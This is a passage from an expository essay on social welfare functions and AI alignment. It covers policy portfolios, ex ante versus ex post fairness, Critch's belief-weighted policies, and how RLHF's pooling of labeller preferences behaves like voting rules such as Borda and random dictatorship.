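The policies (100, 0) and (0, 50) form a perfect portfolio for weighted sums on the time-sharing frontier, since one of them always has the highest sum, whatever the weights. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (Gupta, Moondra and Singh, 2025) uses a similar straight line to show how two solutions can replace an infinite frontier. But both policies score zero when welfare is measured by the product or the minimum. How useful a portfolio is depends on which welfare functions it was built for, and someone who sees only these two policies could conclude that no compromise exists.

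Some families need much longer lists than others. Gupta, Moondra and Singh (2023), in *Balancing Notions of Equity*, study costs instead of benefits. Each function in their first family adds up the k highest costs, for some k. A second, larger family weights every cost by rank, with the most weight on the highest cost, and is the counterpart of the generalised Gini function. If a single solution is within some factor of the best for every k, it is within the same factor for every set of rank weights. This can fail for a list of two or more solutions, because each may be good for a different k and a set of rank weights combines several values of k. For the first family, the number of solutions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. For the second, they construct problems in which it grows almost as fast as a power of that number, even with a loose standard of approximation.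 Simple problems, such as dividing identical jobs among workers of different speeds, still have short lists.

A high α can also hide a large loss to one person. If twelve people have equal welfare and one of them loses 24% of it, the average falls by only 2%, so the policy reaches 0.98 of the best average. Another policy on the list may protect the worst-off person's welfare, but the organisation will adopt only one policy. The list should therefore show each person's or group's welfare under every policy, as Kim and colleagues do for age and education groups.

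The power means in these portfolios also give every group equal weight. In the disaster simulation, the clusters range from 36 to 2,782 people, so a person in the smallest cluster has about 77 times as much influence on the score as a person in the largest. In the time-sharing example, Ben never ends up better off than Ana under equal weights. If his welfare deserved nine times the weight of hers, the best policy by the weighted average would be (0, 50), with a score of 45. The best policy on the three-policy list, (33.3, 33.3), would score 33.3.

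Covering every set of weights is rarely feasible. Gupta and colleagues show that a list of policies covering all weighted sums may have to grow exponentially with the number of objectives, while a list for equally weighted families that range from the sum to the welfare of the worst-off grows only logarithmically. Covering a few sets of weights is much easier. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) treats the equally weighted power mean as one case of a weighted family. For any fixed weights that add up to one, the weighted mean also never falls as p rises, so the line search still works if it starts at a p low enough for the smallest weight. An aid agency could run the search once with equal weights for clusters and once with weights proportional to population, then see which policies appear only when small clusters count as much as large ones.

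## Chance and disagreement about the facts

A designer can let the system pick a policy at random from a short list. Suppose three policies give Ana and Ben welfare of (10, 1), (5, 5) and (1, 10). A fair coin toss between the two unequal policies gives each of them an expected 5.5, more than the 5 they would get from the equal policy, but it always leaves one of them with 1.

### Welfare before and after the toss

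A judgment is ex ante if it uses people's expected welfare before anyone knows the result, and ex post if it uses the welfare they end up with. To score the toss ex ante, the designer averages each person's welfare over the possible results and then applies the welfare function. To score it ex post, the designer applies the welfare function to each result and then averages the scores.

| Welfare function | (5, 5) | Toss, ex ante | Toss, ex post |
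|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 11 | 11 |
| Product | 25 | 30.25 | 10 |
| Minimum | 5 | 5.5 | 1 |

Taking expected values before or after combining individual welfare makes no difference to the sum, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. For the product and the minimum, the order determines whether the coin toss ranks above the equal policy.

Random choice also makes the set of expected welfare vectors convex, because lotteries between (10, 1) and (1, 10) fill in the line between them. The two expected levels add up to 11 everywhere on this line but only to 10 under the equal policy, so that policy lies below the line and is no longer efficient in expectation. It is still efficient ex post, because every run ends at one of the original three vectors. The fact that weighted sums cannot select (5, 5) is therefore a defect only for a designer who cares about final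 outcomes.

Researchers in reinforcement learning call the ex ante criterion "scalarised expected returns" and the ex post one "expected scalarised returns". *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) compares two policies, one of which earns 50% more on average on both objectives but gets a combined score of zero in every run. That policy is the better one under the ex ante criterion and the worse one under the ex post criterion. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) recommends the ex post criterion for a patient weighing a cure against side effects, because the patient goes through the treatment only once. It recommends the ex ante criterion for policies that run many times.

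With several people, it also matters whether the choice affects the same people each time. If Ana and Ben face the choice on two days, the system can give them (10, 1) and then (1, 10). Both end up with 11, compared with 10 from two days of the equal policy, and neither takes any risk. If each choice affects a different pair, a good result for one pair does not compensate the loser in another.

Researchers who train fair systems disagree about whether to maximise expected welfare or the welfare of expected returns. Fan and colleagues maximise expected welfare because they don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode and only evens out on average. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximises the welfare of expected returns, arguing that expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness because the welfare function is not linear. But the lack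 of linearity only explains why the two criteria differ, not which of them measures fairness.

### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, argued that fair chances matter in themselves. *Assessing risky social situations* (Fleurbaey, 2009) gives a version of his example in which only one of two people can have a prize worth 4. The outcome is (4, 0) if Ana gets the prize and (0, 4) if Ben does. Suppose these outcomes are equally good. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that society ranks prospects by their expected social utility, so tossing a coin for the prize must be as good as handing it to Ana. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a chance.

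People who agree with Diamond can keep the Pareto condition for prospects and apply their concern for equality to expected welfare. If they rank prospects by the product of each person's expected welfare, the toss for the prize scores 2 × 2 = 4, and giving the prize to Ana scores 0.

Fleurbaey uses climate change to illustrate a strange consequence of this view. Suppose that either the tropics will suffer while the far north and south gain, or the reverse, and that both results are much worse than no change. If nobody's expected welfare falls, the change counts as harmless on the ex ante view, even though each possible result counts as a disaster. The same happens with Ana and Ben. A designer who maximises the product of expectations prefers (5, 5) to both (10, 1) and (1, 10), but prefers the toss to (5, 5). The designer chooses the toss knowing that they will think its result worse than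 (5, 5).

The designer may also want to toss the coin again. Once the coin has given Ana 10 and Ben 1, the product is 10, while a new toss would score 30.25. Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal replied that expected welfare should count only at one relevant time, so after the first toss Ben has had his chance. This rule stops the repeated tossing but doesn't help with the climate example.

People accept some policies that treat everyone equally only ex ante. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) gives the example of randomised medical trials, in which similar patients have the same chances and then receive different treatments. Such trials give limited support for tossing a coin between Ana and Ben, because medical ethics allows a trial only when nobody can say in advance that one treatment is better, whereas the designer already knows that one person will end up with 1.

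### The case for judging final outcomes

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) imagine that two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them both with one of two medicines. The first leaves each child with moderately poor sight, a utility of 0.8. The second leaves one child with perfect sight, a utility of 1, and the other with very poor sight, a utility of 0.65, and each child is equally likely to get perfect sight. The second medicine gives each child a higher expected utility, 0.825, so a guardian who cared only about that child would choose it.

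Teresa gives priority to the worse off, so she would choose the first medicine if she knew which child would lose from the second. She also knows that she would do so whichever child it was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the first medicine now, since more information could not change her mind. The guardians agree on the second medicine only because they don't know what will happen. If they knew, one of them would object.

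The result depends on how much priority Teresa gives to the worse off. The product ranks (1, 0.65) above (0.8, 0.8), by 0.65 to 0.64, so a system that maximised Nash welfare would choose the second medicine even with full information. The power mean with p = −1 ranks (0.8, 0.8) higher, by 0.8 to 0.788, which conflicts with the guardians' unanimous choice.

The argument also doesn't apply when only one person is at risk or when everyone shares the same fate. Teresa might be treating only Adam, for example. She would then prefer the second medicine if she knew he would be lucky and the first if she knew he wouldn't. With full information she wouldn't always make the same choice, so she can reasonably go by his expected utility.

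Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve apply their argument to the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2009 recommendation against routine breast cancer screening for women in their forties. For each woman, the expected harm slightly outweighed the expected benefit, but screening would have greatly helped those with undiagnosed cancer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor acting for one woman shouldn't recommend a test that is bad for her on balance. But they argue that public officials are also responsible for how health is distributed, so the small expected loss to each woman need not rule out screening.

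An AI system that advises individual patients has the doctor's role, while one that allocates a health budget has a role closer to that of the officials. Even in budget allocation, overruling everyone's informed choice to benefit people nobody can yet identify needs a strong justification, such as a large gain for the worst off with a very small expected loss for each person.

### Counting fair chances within outcomes

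One way to reconcile the two views is to count having had a fair chance as part of the outcome. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve point out that Teresa can then consider losing after a fair toss less unfair than losing without one, and prefer tossing for the prize whatever the result. They leave open whether fair chances have this value. On a rival view, a toss is useful only because it prevents favouritism, and Teresa doesn't need one if everybody knows she is impartial. Bardier, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2022), in *Accounting for Ex Ante Fairness in Ex Post Welfare Assessment*, also try to include fair chances when judging final outcomes.

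By the geometric mean, the equal policy scores 5 and each unequal policy scores 3.16, so tossing a coin between the unequal policies is better only if the fair chance itself is worth more than 1.84. When the prize can't be shared, tossing is better if the fair chance has any positive value.

A simpler proposal is to average the ex ante and ex post scores. With the product, the toss then scores about 20.1, so it loses to (5, 5), which scores 25. But it beats an equal policy of (4, 4), which scores 16, even though both of the toss's possible results score only 10. Fleurbaey rejects such averages because they combine the drawbacks of both criteria.

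Another option is to set separate requirements for chances and results. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) describes work on lotteries that divide goods so that nobody envies anyone else's chances, and any envy of another person's final share would disappear if we ignored one item in it.

### Risks that everyone shares

Suppose Ana and Ben will either both have a welfare of 10 or both have a welfare of 1, with equal probability. Each has an expected welfare of 5.5, and they will be equal either way. A designer who adds up the logarithms of their welfare would still prefer giving each of them 4 for sure, which scores 2.77 against an average of 2.30 for the gamble. Fleurbaey objects that a concern for equality cannot justify overriding people's attitudes to risk when everyone will be equal anyway.

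The expected product has the opposite fault. It ranks the same gamble, at 50.5, above a guaranteed (6, 6), at 36, although the gamble gives both people lower expected welfare. The product, its logarithm and the geometric mean rank guaranteed outcomes the same way, but they can rank gambles differently.

Fleurbaey's solution is to score each outcome by the welfare level that would be equally good if everyone had it, and then average these scores across outcomes. For Nash welfare this level is the geometric mean, and for the other power means it is the power mean itself. The gamble scores 5.5, which ranks it between (4, 4) and (6, 6), as both people would want. The toss between (10, 1) and (1, 10) scores 3.16, so the equal policy still ranks above it.

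A drawback of this is that people whom a decision doesn't affect can change the ranking. For example, Ana and Ben can both have 7 for certain, or take a gamble with equal chances of both having 16 and both having 0. A third person, Carla, has the same welfare either way. Under the power mean with p = 0.5, the gamble scores higher if Carla has 0 (3.56 to 3.11), but the certain option scores higher if she has 100 (26.0 to 23.6). Fleurbaey notes that planners might even have to consider how well off people were who are now dead.

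### Why maximising expected Nash welfare needs memory

A system that judges final outcomes needs a record of what people have already received. Suppose it serves one person in each of two rounds, and being served is worth 1. Alternating between Ana and Ben always gives (1, 1), with a product of 1. If the system tosses a coin each round, half the time it serves the same person twice and the product is 0, so the expected product is 0.5. No other fixed probability of serving Ana gives a higher expected product. The ex ante criterion doesn't distinguish the two methods, because each person's expected total is 1 under both.

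Following a timetable would be enough in this case, but Fan and colleagues give an example where the system needs memory. Chance first gives a unit to one of n users, and the system can then give a unit to all but one of them. If it remembers who received the first unit, it can leave that person out, and everybody ends up with 1. Without memory, it has to guess whom to leave out and is right with probability 1/n. A wrong guess leaves one user with nothing, which makes Nash welfare zero, so expected Nash welfare is 1/n.

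Standard algorithms also have difficulty with memory. Ordinary reinforcement learning calculates the value of an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of what follows. Products don't add up this way. Serving Ana and then Ben yields (1, 0) and then (0, 1), each with a product of 0, but the totals are (1, 1), with a product of 1. Hayes and colleagues note that many methods therefore cannot use the ex post criterion when the utility function is not linear.

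Fan and colleagues prove that the problem is hard even without chance, because it includes dividing indivisible items among people one item at a time. Probably no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the best Nash welfare for every such division. Maximising the Nash welfare of expected rewards is much easier if the system can randomise.

Fan and colleagues' method, Welfare Q-Learning, keeps a running total of what each user has received and stores a vector of expected future rewards for each action. It adds the two and chooses the action whose sum gives the highest welfare. In simulations of a taxi serving several routes and a robot gathering gold, gems and swords, it achieved higher Nash welfare than the best weighted sum, a policy that served each objective in turn, and a version without the running total. When the reward for swords was raised, the weighted-sum policy switched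 to swords and neglected gems, but the balance under Nash welfare barely changed.

The method doesn't fully solve the problem, because it averages future rewards before it applies the welfare function. If an action leads with equal chance to (10, 1) or (1, 10), the method scores it as (5.5, 5.5) and ranks it above a guaranteed (5, 5). Fan and colleagues prove that the stored estimates converge, but not that the resulting policy is optimal.

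Even with a perfect memory, the system may commit resources too early. *Fair Prophets* (2026) finds that when decisions cannot be reversed, the ex post criterion depends on how much of the budget is left when later people's needs become known. A system that runs for years also needs a rule for how long past allocations should count. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes reducing their weight over time. With a discount factor of 0.9, a unit that Ben received ten rounds ago would count as about 0.35 today.

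### When people disagree about the odds

These comparisons assume that everybody agrees on the probabilities. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asked what an efficient policy looks like when two people share a system but hold different beliefs. Each person judges a policy by the utility they expect from it, given their own beliefs. A policy is efficient if no other policy looks better to one person without looking worse to the other.

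In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) develop the result with a robot that will divide a cake between two people, here called Ana and Ben. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Ana is 90% sure that it will be red and Ben is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right about the colour, each has an expected utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from sharing it equally.

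A robot that keeps fixed weights cannot carry out this bet. The colour has no effect on anyone's utility, so the robot has no reason to treat a red cake differently from a green one. If Ana's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, the robot always cuts the cake in half. If her weight is above 2/3, she always gets the whole cake, and if it is below 1/3, Ben always does.

Critch's theorem gives the weights that an efficient policy needs. Because the system can randomise among policies, every efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's expectations. Each expectation is an average over everything the system might observe, weighted by that person's probabilities. What the system does after observing o affects only the part of the sum that concerns o, so it should then maximise

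w_A × P_A(o) × E_A[U_A | o] + w_B × P_B(o) × E_B[U_B | o],

where w_A is Ana's starting weight, P_A(o) is the probability she gave to the observation, and E_A[U_A | o] is the utility she expects once she knows o. The terms for Ben have the same meaning.

Each person's weight is thus multiplied by how well their beliefs predicted the observation. Suppose Ana and Ben start with equal weights and gave it probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3. Their weights become 0.45 and 0.15, or 0.75 and 0.25 when scaled to add up to one. A second observation with the same probabilities moves them to 0.9 and 0.1. If Ana and Ben have the same beliefs, both weights are always multiplied by the same number, and the system follows Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum. (If a starting weight is zero, the theorem guarantees only weak efficiency.)

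The calculation looks like Bayesian updating, the standard way to revise beliefs given evidence, but someone who predicts well gains more influence over the system's goals as well as its forecasts. Critch and Russell hope this will make shared systems more attractive. Two countries that each expect to gain from a joint system may be less likely to race to build their own.

Critch acknowledges several gaps. Serving only one person is also efficient, and the theorem does not account for what each person could get by refusing to cooperate. People may misreport their beliefs. If Ana pretends to think that red and green are equally likely, she still gets the whole cake when it is red. When it is green, her weight is about 0.36 instead of 0.1, so she gets half. Her expected utility by her real beliefs rises from 27 to 29, while Ben's falls from 27 to 18, which is less than he would expect from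 sharing the cake.

### Agreement for contradictory reasons

Both people want the bet on the cake, so the Pareto condition for preferences favours it. But Ana wants it because she thinks the cake will be red, and Ben because he thinks it will be green. If the true probability of red is q, the bet gives Ana an expected utility of 30q and Ben 30(1 − q). These add up to 30, while sharing the cake gives a total of 40, so the bet is worse than sharing for at least one of them whatever q is.

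Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this kind of agreement spurious. He argues that people's preferences alone do not give an outside observer a reason to choose what they prefer. The observer must also consider their reasons, and here there is no shared reason to endorse. Two reasonable people can hold different beliefs, and the combination of those beliefs makes their agreement misleading. Mongin also distinguishes the Pareto principle from the claim that a change is good if it increases everyone's welfare. No single set of probabilities implies that the bet increases everyone's expected welfare.

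Critch could reply that Ana and Ben are entitled to bet, and that he assumes each knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees. This is a good reply when Ana and Ben are negotiating a contract over something they own. It is weaker when a designer wants to do what is best for them, because the designer must use some estimate of the probabilities, and no single estimate makes the bet better for both.

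An alternative is to combine people's beliefs into one set of probabilities and their utilities into one welfare function, then maximise expected welfare. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that, under mild further conditions, any method that combines beliefs and utilities separately must either make somebody a dictator or sometimes override a unanimous preference.

In the cake example, suppose the group's probability of red is between Ana's 0.9 and Ben's 0.1. If it is 0.5, the bet scores 15 whatever the weights, less than the 20 for half a cake each, so the group rejects a bet that both people want. Even if the group adopts Ana's 0.9, it prefers the bet only if her utility has a weight above 0.71. If half a cake were worth 26.9 instead of 20, both people would still want the bet, but her weight would have to exceed 0.995. To respect their agreement in every such case, the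 group must adopt one person's beliefs and give weight only to that person's interests.

Critch's rule avoids the impossibility because it doesn't combine beliefs and utilities separately. It ties each person's influence to how accurate their predictions turn out to be, which is appropriate if the system is settling a bet. For a system meant to benefit people, it is better to use the best-supported probabilities and give up the Pareto condition where agreement depends on contradictory beliefs. Under Critch's rule, a hospital's system could give a patient less care because she had been wrong about how many beds would be free.

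## Which point the training of language models picks

Developers of language models rarely choose a welfare function or compute a frontier. They usually train one model on many people's choices, and the training method determines how the model trades one person's interests against another's.

### How pooled labels become a rule

In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model to labellers' choices. They then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. The reward model usually has no record of who made which choice, so if Ana prefers detailed answers and Ben prefers brief ones, the fit treats their disagreement as one person's inconsistency. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, call this person a "mythical" user and ask how well a model that pleases this user serves the real ones.

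If the reward model can give each answer any score, it ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win. When every answer faces the others equally often, this ranking matches that of the Borda rule, which adds up each answer's positions in people's rankings. Developers who use RLHF therefore use a voting rule, even if they never discussed one. In Gölz and colleagues' analysis, direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that skips the separate reward model, leads to the same policy.

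### How much average welfare pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted policy could achieve to the average utility under the trained policy. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, with differences in utility multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more consistently people choose the answer they prefer. At β = 5, someone with utilities of 1 and 0 for two answers chooses the better one 99.3% of the time.

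Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 20% of users get a utility of 1 from answer a and 0 from every other answer. The other 80% get 0 from a and 0.1 from each of the others. At β = 5, the minority almost always chooses a, while people in the majority choose against it only 62% of the time, so a wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as does every other answer. If each user makes only one comparison, no method can tell from the data which answer is a. A method choosing among many answers therefore has to guess, and will probably pick one with an average utility of about 0.08, when a has about 0.2.

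As the majority's utility shrinks towards zero, this ratio approaches

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β),

which is about 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. No method can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per user. Nash learning from human feedback achieves this minimum. It looks for a policy whose answers win at least half of their comparisons, on average, against those of any other permitted policy. RLHF does worse. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, its distortion is always above the minimum and at most the square of it, or 6.4 at β = 5.

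The penalty can make RLHF much worse. Suppose three answers, a, b and c, have utilities of 0.2, 0 and 1 for 97% of users, and 0, 1 and 0 for the other 3%. If 99% of the answers that labellers see are c, they nearly always compare a and b with c instead of with each other. b wins 3.6% of these comparisons, mostly because of the minority, and a wins 3.2%, so RLHF gives b the higher reward. If the starting model almost never produces c and the penalty prevents this from changing, training pushes the model towards b, even though b's average utility is 0.03 and a's is 0.19. Nash learning would choose a, because a wins 71% of its direct comparisons with b. Gölz and colleagues prove that in cases like this one the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β.

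These are worst cases, so they don't show how much welfare a typical model loses. The ratio also depends on where the utility scale starts. Adding 1 to everybody's utilities changes none of their choices, but it reduces the ratio in the first example from 2.5 to 1.1. The comparisons between methods are more informative than the ratios themselves because they identify a specific weakness of RLHF, its sensitivity to which answers labellers happen to compare.

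### When everyone prefers the answer with the lower reward

In practice, training cannot set each answer's score independently, because the reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared. A common simplification is to score each answer as a weighted sum of a fixed list of features, with learned weights. Ge, Halpern and colleagues prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that RLHF with such linear rewards can violate even the Pareto condition.

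A version of their example has two features, detail and politeness. Two-thirds of labellers value both equally. The rest dislike detail and don't care about politeness. Three answers score (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0) on detail and politeness. The larger group ranks them in this order and the smaller group in the reverse order, so every comparison splits two to one. The best fit gives the answers rewards of about 0.94, 0.47 and 0. The second answer is as polite as the first but has half the detail and half the reward, so the fit must put all its weight on detail.

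Suppose each answer also has a slightly less detailed copy, and the copy of the last answer is slightly more polite too, with features (−0.01, 0.02). The larger group prefers this copy to the original because the gain in politeness exceeds the loss of detail. The smaller group also prefers it, because it is less detailed. But the new answers barely change the reward model's fit, so it still gives politeness almost no weight and gives the copy a lower reward than the original. Training would then steer the language model away from the copy, even though both groups prefer it.

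The theorem covers the Bradley-Terry model and most other convex losses, which are easily minimised penalties for misranking answers. Ge and colleagues show that using only the majority's choice in each pair does not solve the problem either. Their rule first excludes any ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. It then scores each answer by how many others it beats by majority vote. It gives first place to the highest-scoring answer that some linear reward could put first, and fills the other places in the same way. The rule runs in reasonable time, but Ge and colleagues offer it as a theoretical benchmark and do not claim that it trains better models.

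Fitting respects unanimous preferences if each answer can have any reward, but it can violate them even when rewards are more complex than linear functions. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves this for polynomial rewards of any fixed degree and for small neural networks of any fixed width. The paper's explanation is that disagreement between labellers limits how large the weights can become, and fitting uses the available weight for the most common comparisons and those between very different answers. Under some further assumptions, linear rewards do satisfy the Pareto condition in an idealised case where comparisons cover all directions evenly and the answers always differ by the same amount. Developers might therefore reduce the problem by choosing more carefully which answers to compare.

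The harm in these examples is small because the two answers are nearly the same. Unanimity is also rare among thousands of labellers. Hollender and Kraiczy think the condition matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model is clearly flawed if it prefers an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful.

### The space of attainable impacts

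In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe geometrically how pooled training affects each person. They assume that utilities are linear, so each person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, with weights fixed for that person.

Suppose one model answers both Ana and Ben. On half of all questions it chooses between a detailed and a brief answer, and on the other half between a funny and a plain one. A detailed answer is worth 10 more than a brief one to Ana and 4 less to Ben. A funny answer is worth 2 more than a plain one to Ana and 3 less to Ben.

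Wojtowicz and colleagues summarise a model by its impact, which measures how much more of each feature its answers contain than randomly picked answers would. For each question, they multiply the difference in features between the two answers by P − ½, where P is the probability that the model gives the first answer, and then average the results over all questions. A model that always gives the detailed answer has an impact on detail of ½ × (1 − ½) = ¼, because only half the questions involve detail. If d is the impact on detail and h the impact on humour, Ana's welfare is 10d + 2h and Ben's is −4d − 3h, so random answers would give each of them a welfare of zero.

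Both d and h can take any value from −¼ to ¼, so the attainable impacts form a square. With more features and questions, the shape has more sides, but it is always convex because each question adds its own range of possible impacts to the total. A model with few parameters can't set the probability for each question separately, but Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can still reach every impact inside the shape and get as close as we like to the edge.

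Total welfare is 6d − h, so impacts with equal totals lie on straight lines. The line with the highest total that still reaches the square touches it at the corner where d is ¼ and h is −¼. At that corner, the model always gives detailed, plain answers, and Ana's welfare is 2 and Ben's is −0.25. Weighting Ana's and Ben's welfare differently tilts the lines and can move the best point to another corner.

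### Pooled training as a randomly drawn labeller

Pooled RLHF usually doesn't lead to one of these corners. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that its impact is the same as if the model answered each question by drawing a labeller at random and copying their choice. This is because, at the best fit, the average difference in features is the same whether we weight by the model's probabilities or by how often labellers made each choice, and the impact depends only on this average. The result assumes that the mix of questions is the same in training and in use.

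If Ana and Ben each label half of the data and always choose the answer they prefer, every question splits evenly. The model then gives a detailed answer half the time and a funny answer half the time, and both people end up with a welfare of 0. This is inefficient because detail matters much more to Ana than to Ben, while humour matters slightly more to Ben. A model whose answers are always plain, and detailed 75% of the time, gives Ana a welfare of 0.75 and Ben 0.25, which is better for both.

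This result concerns a model that chooses answers with the probabilities in the fitted reward model, whereas Gölz and colleagues consider one that maximises reward. If two labellers shared Ana's tastes and one shared Ben's, the first model would give detailed answers two-thirds of the time and the second would always give them. Real training can produce a model between these two, depending on how heavily it penalises moving away from the starting model. The random labeller therefore describes the reward model well, but not necessarily the model that training produces.

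When labellers always choose the answer they prefer and each labels the same share of every kind of question, pooled RLHF becomes a random dictatorship, in which everyone has a fixed chance of deciding. Nobody can gain by lying under this rule, because exaggerating a preference doesn't change which answer the labeller chooses. The same holds for any rule that settles each question by a vote in which extra support never hurts an answer. But votes don't measure how much people care, so random dictatorship can lose almost all of the attainable welfare when one person very strongly prefers one answer and nearly everyone else slightly prefers the other.

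If labellers are less consistent, their choices carry some information about how strong their preferences are. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in that case, a labeller always gains by choosing as though their preferences were stronger than they are. A developer who wants the model to respond to strength of preference therefore has to accept this incentive to exaggerate, or find other evidence of what people have at stake.

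### Why a welfare floor acts like extra weight

Maximising total welfare leaves Ben worse off than random answers would. A designer can prevent this by setting a floor for each person's welfare and maximising the total subject to those floors. A floor of zero is always feasible, since random answers give everybody zero.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the result also maximises an ordinary weighted sum, in which each person's weight is

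wₙ + ηₙ,

where wₙ is the person's original weight and ηₙ is an extra weight. The extra weight is never negative, and it is zero for anyone who ends up above their floor. In the example, Ana and Ben both start with a weight of 1. The floor requires the model to cut detailed answers from 100% to 87.5%. To make the weighted sum accept this compromise, a further unit of detail must add as much for Ana as it subtracts for Ben. This happens when Ben's weight is 2.5, because 1 × 10 = 2.5 × 4. His extra weight is therefore 1.5.

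The extra weight also equals the total welfare lost per unit increase in Ben's floor. Raising the floor by 0.1 lowers total welfare by 0.15, because Ben gains 0.1 and Ana loses 0.25. The table shows the results of several rules in this example.

| Rule | Detailed answers | Funny answers | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 100% | 0% | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Highest total with a floor of 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1.38 | 0 | 1.38 |
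| Highest product | 73.8% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| Highest minimum | 67.9% | 0% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| Pooled RLHF | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximising the minimum is the same as setting the highest floor that everyone can have at once. A less strict alternative allows each person to lose up to a fixed fraction of what society gains. With a "public spirit" of 0.2, for example, nobody may lose more than a quarter of the social gain. Losses and gains are measured from a starting point that the designer chooses.

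The equivalence between floors and weights has two limits. First, with weights of 1 and 2.5, every mix of detailed and brief answers ties, so the designer still has to impose the floor. Second, the extra weight Ben needs depends on the circumstances. If questions about humour became more common, he would gain more from plain answers and might need no extra weight. A floor therefore guarantees Ben a level of welfare rather than setting how much his welfare counts compared with Ana's, as a fixed weight would.

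### Four sets of human choices

Wojtowicz and colleagues applied these rules to choices people had made about kidney patients, recipients of donated food, trolley problems and language models' answers. They estimated each participant's preferences from that person's choices. The largest analysis used Community Alignment, a collection of more than 200,000 comparisons that people in five countries made between models' answers. The analysis covered the 2,387 annotators who had made at least 20 comparisons, and it described the answers by 15 features.

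On that data, the highest-average rule, pooled RLHF and random dictatorship each left some annotators worse off than random answers would have. These were the annotators who mostly disagreed with the model's choices. As the researchers made choices more predictable, the gap between the best-off and worst-off annotators widened.

With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level, but average welfare dropped, and dropped further as the floor rose towards zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues plot this drop but don't state it as a percentage. They attribute it to a small number of annotators at the floor, because protecting them lowers everyone else's welfare. But their evidence about who these annotators are is weak. When they split each annotator's data in half and used each half to estimate how much every person's participation affects every other person, the two sets of estimates had a correlation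 of only 0.39.

They do give percentages for random dictatorship, which pooled RLHF approaches when labellers are consistent. The table's last column gives the average gap between the larger and smaller sides across all questions, so 0.60 corresponds to an 80–20 split.

| Choices about | Total welfare lost under random dictatorship | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 15.7% | 0.66 |
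| Language models' answers | 26.0% | 0.60 |
| Donated food | 31.0% | 0.52 |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 |

Random dictatorship, which lets a randomly chosen person decide, loses less welfare when people agree more. None of these losses is close to the worst case, which requires a minority with much stronger preferences than everyone else. Random dictatorship also spread welfare most evenly when choices were very predictable, so a designer who cares about equality might accept some of the loss.

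The assumption of linear utilities held up fairly well. Adding squared features clearly improved predictions only for kidney patients. On all four datasets, a designer who used linear utilities when the squared version was correct would lose at most 4.0% of total welfare. A more serious weakness is that these welfare numbers are inferred from how consistently people choose, so a careless annotator seems to have little at stake. The features may also leave out things that people care about.

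### Methods that state their rule

The idea of choosing a welfare function openly is older than most of this theory. In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) trained a model with 70 billion parameters to write statements that a group could agree on. In 746 small groups, 3,211 people in the UK wrote opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. A reward model learned to predict how strongly each person would agree with a statement, given that person's opinion. For each group, the system wrote 16 candidate statements, combined the members' predicted agreement with each one using a power mean, and showed the group the statement with the highest score.

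Participants preferred these statements to those of models without this training more than 70% of the time, and to the best opinion written by a person more than 65% of the time. These results came from maximising average agreement. In a further experiment, Bakker and colleagues varied the welfare function and found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest agreement rating, although one would expect maximising the minimum to help the most dissatisfied member. One possible explanation is that all 16 statements came from the same model and differed too little. The welfare function matters only if some candidates favour one member at another's expense, because any of these functions would select a statement that had the highest predicted agreement for every member.

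In this experiment, whose opinions the system used mattered more than the formula for combining them. When the researchers silently omitted some members' opinions, those members were more likely to disagree with the result.

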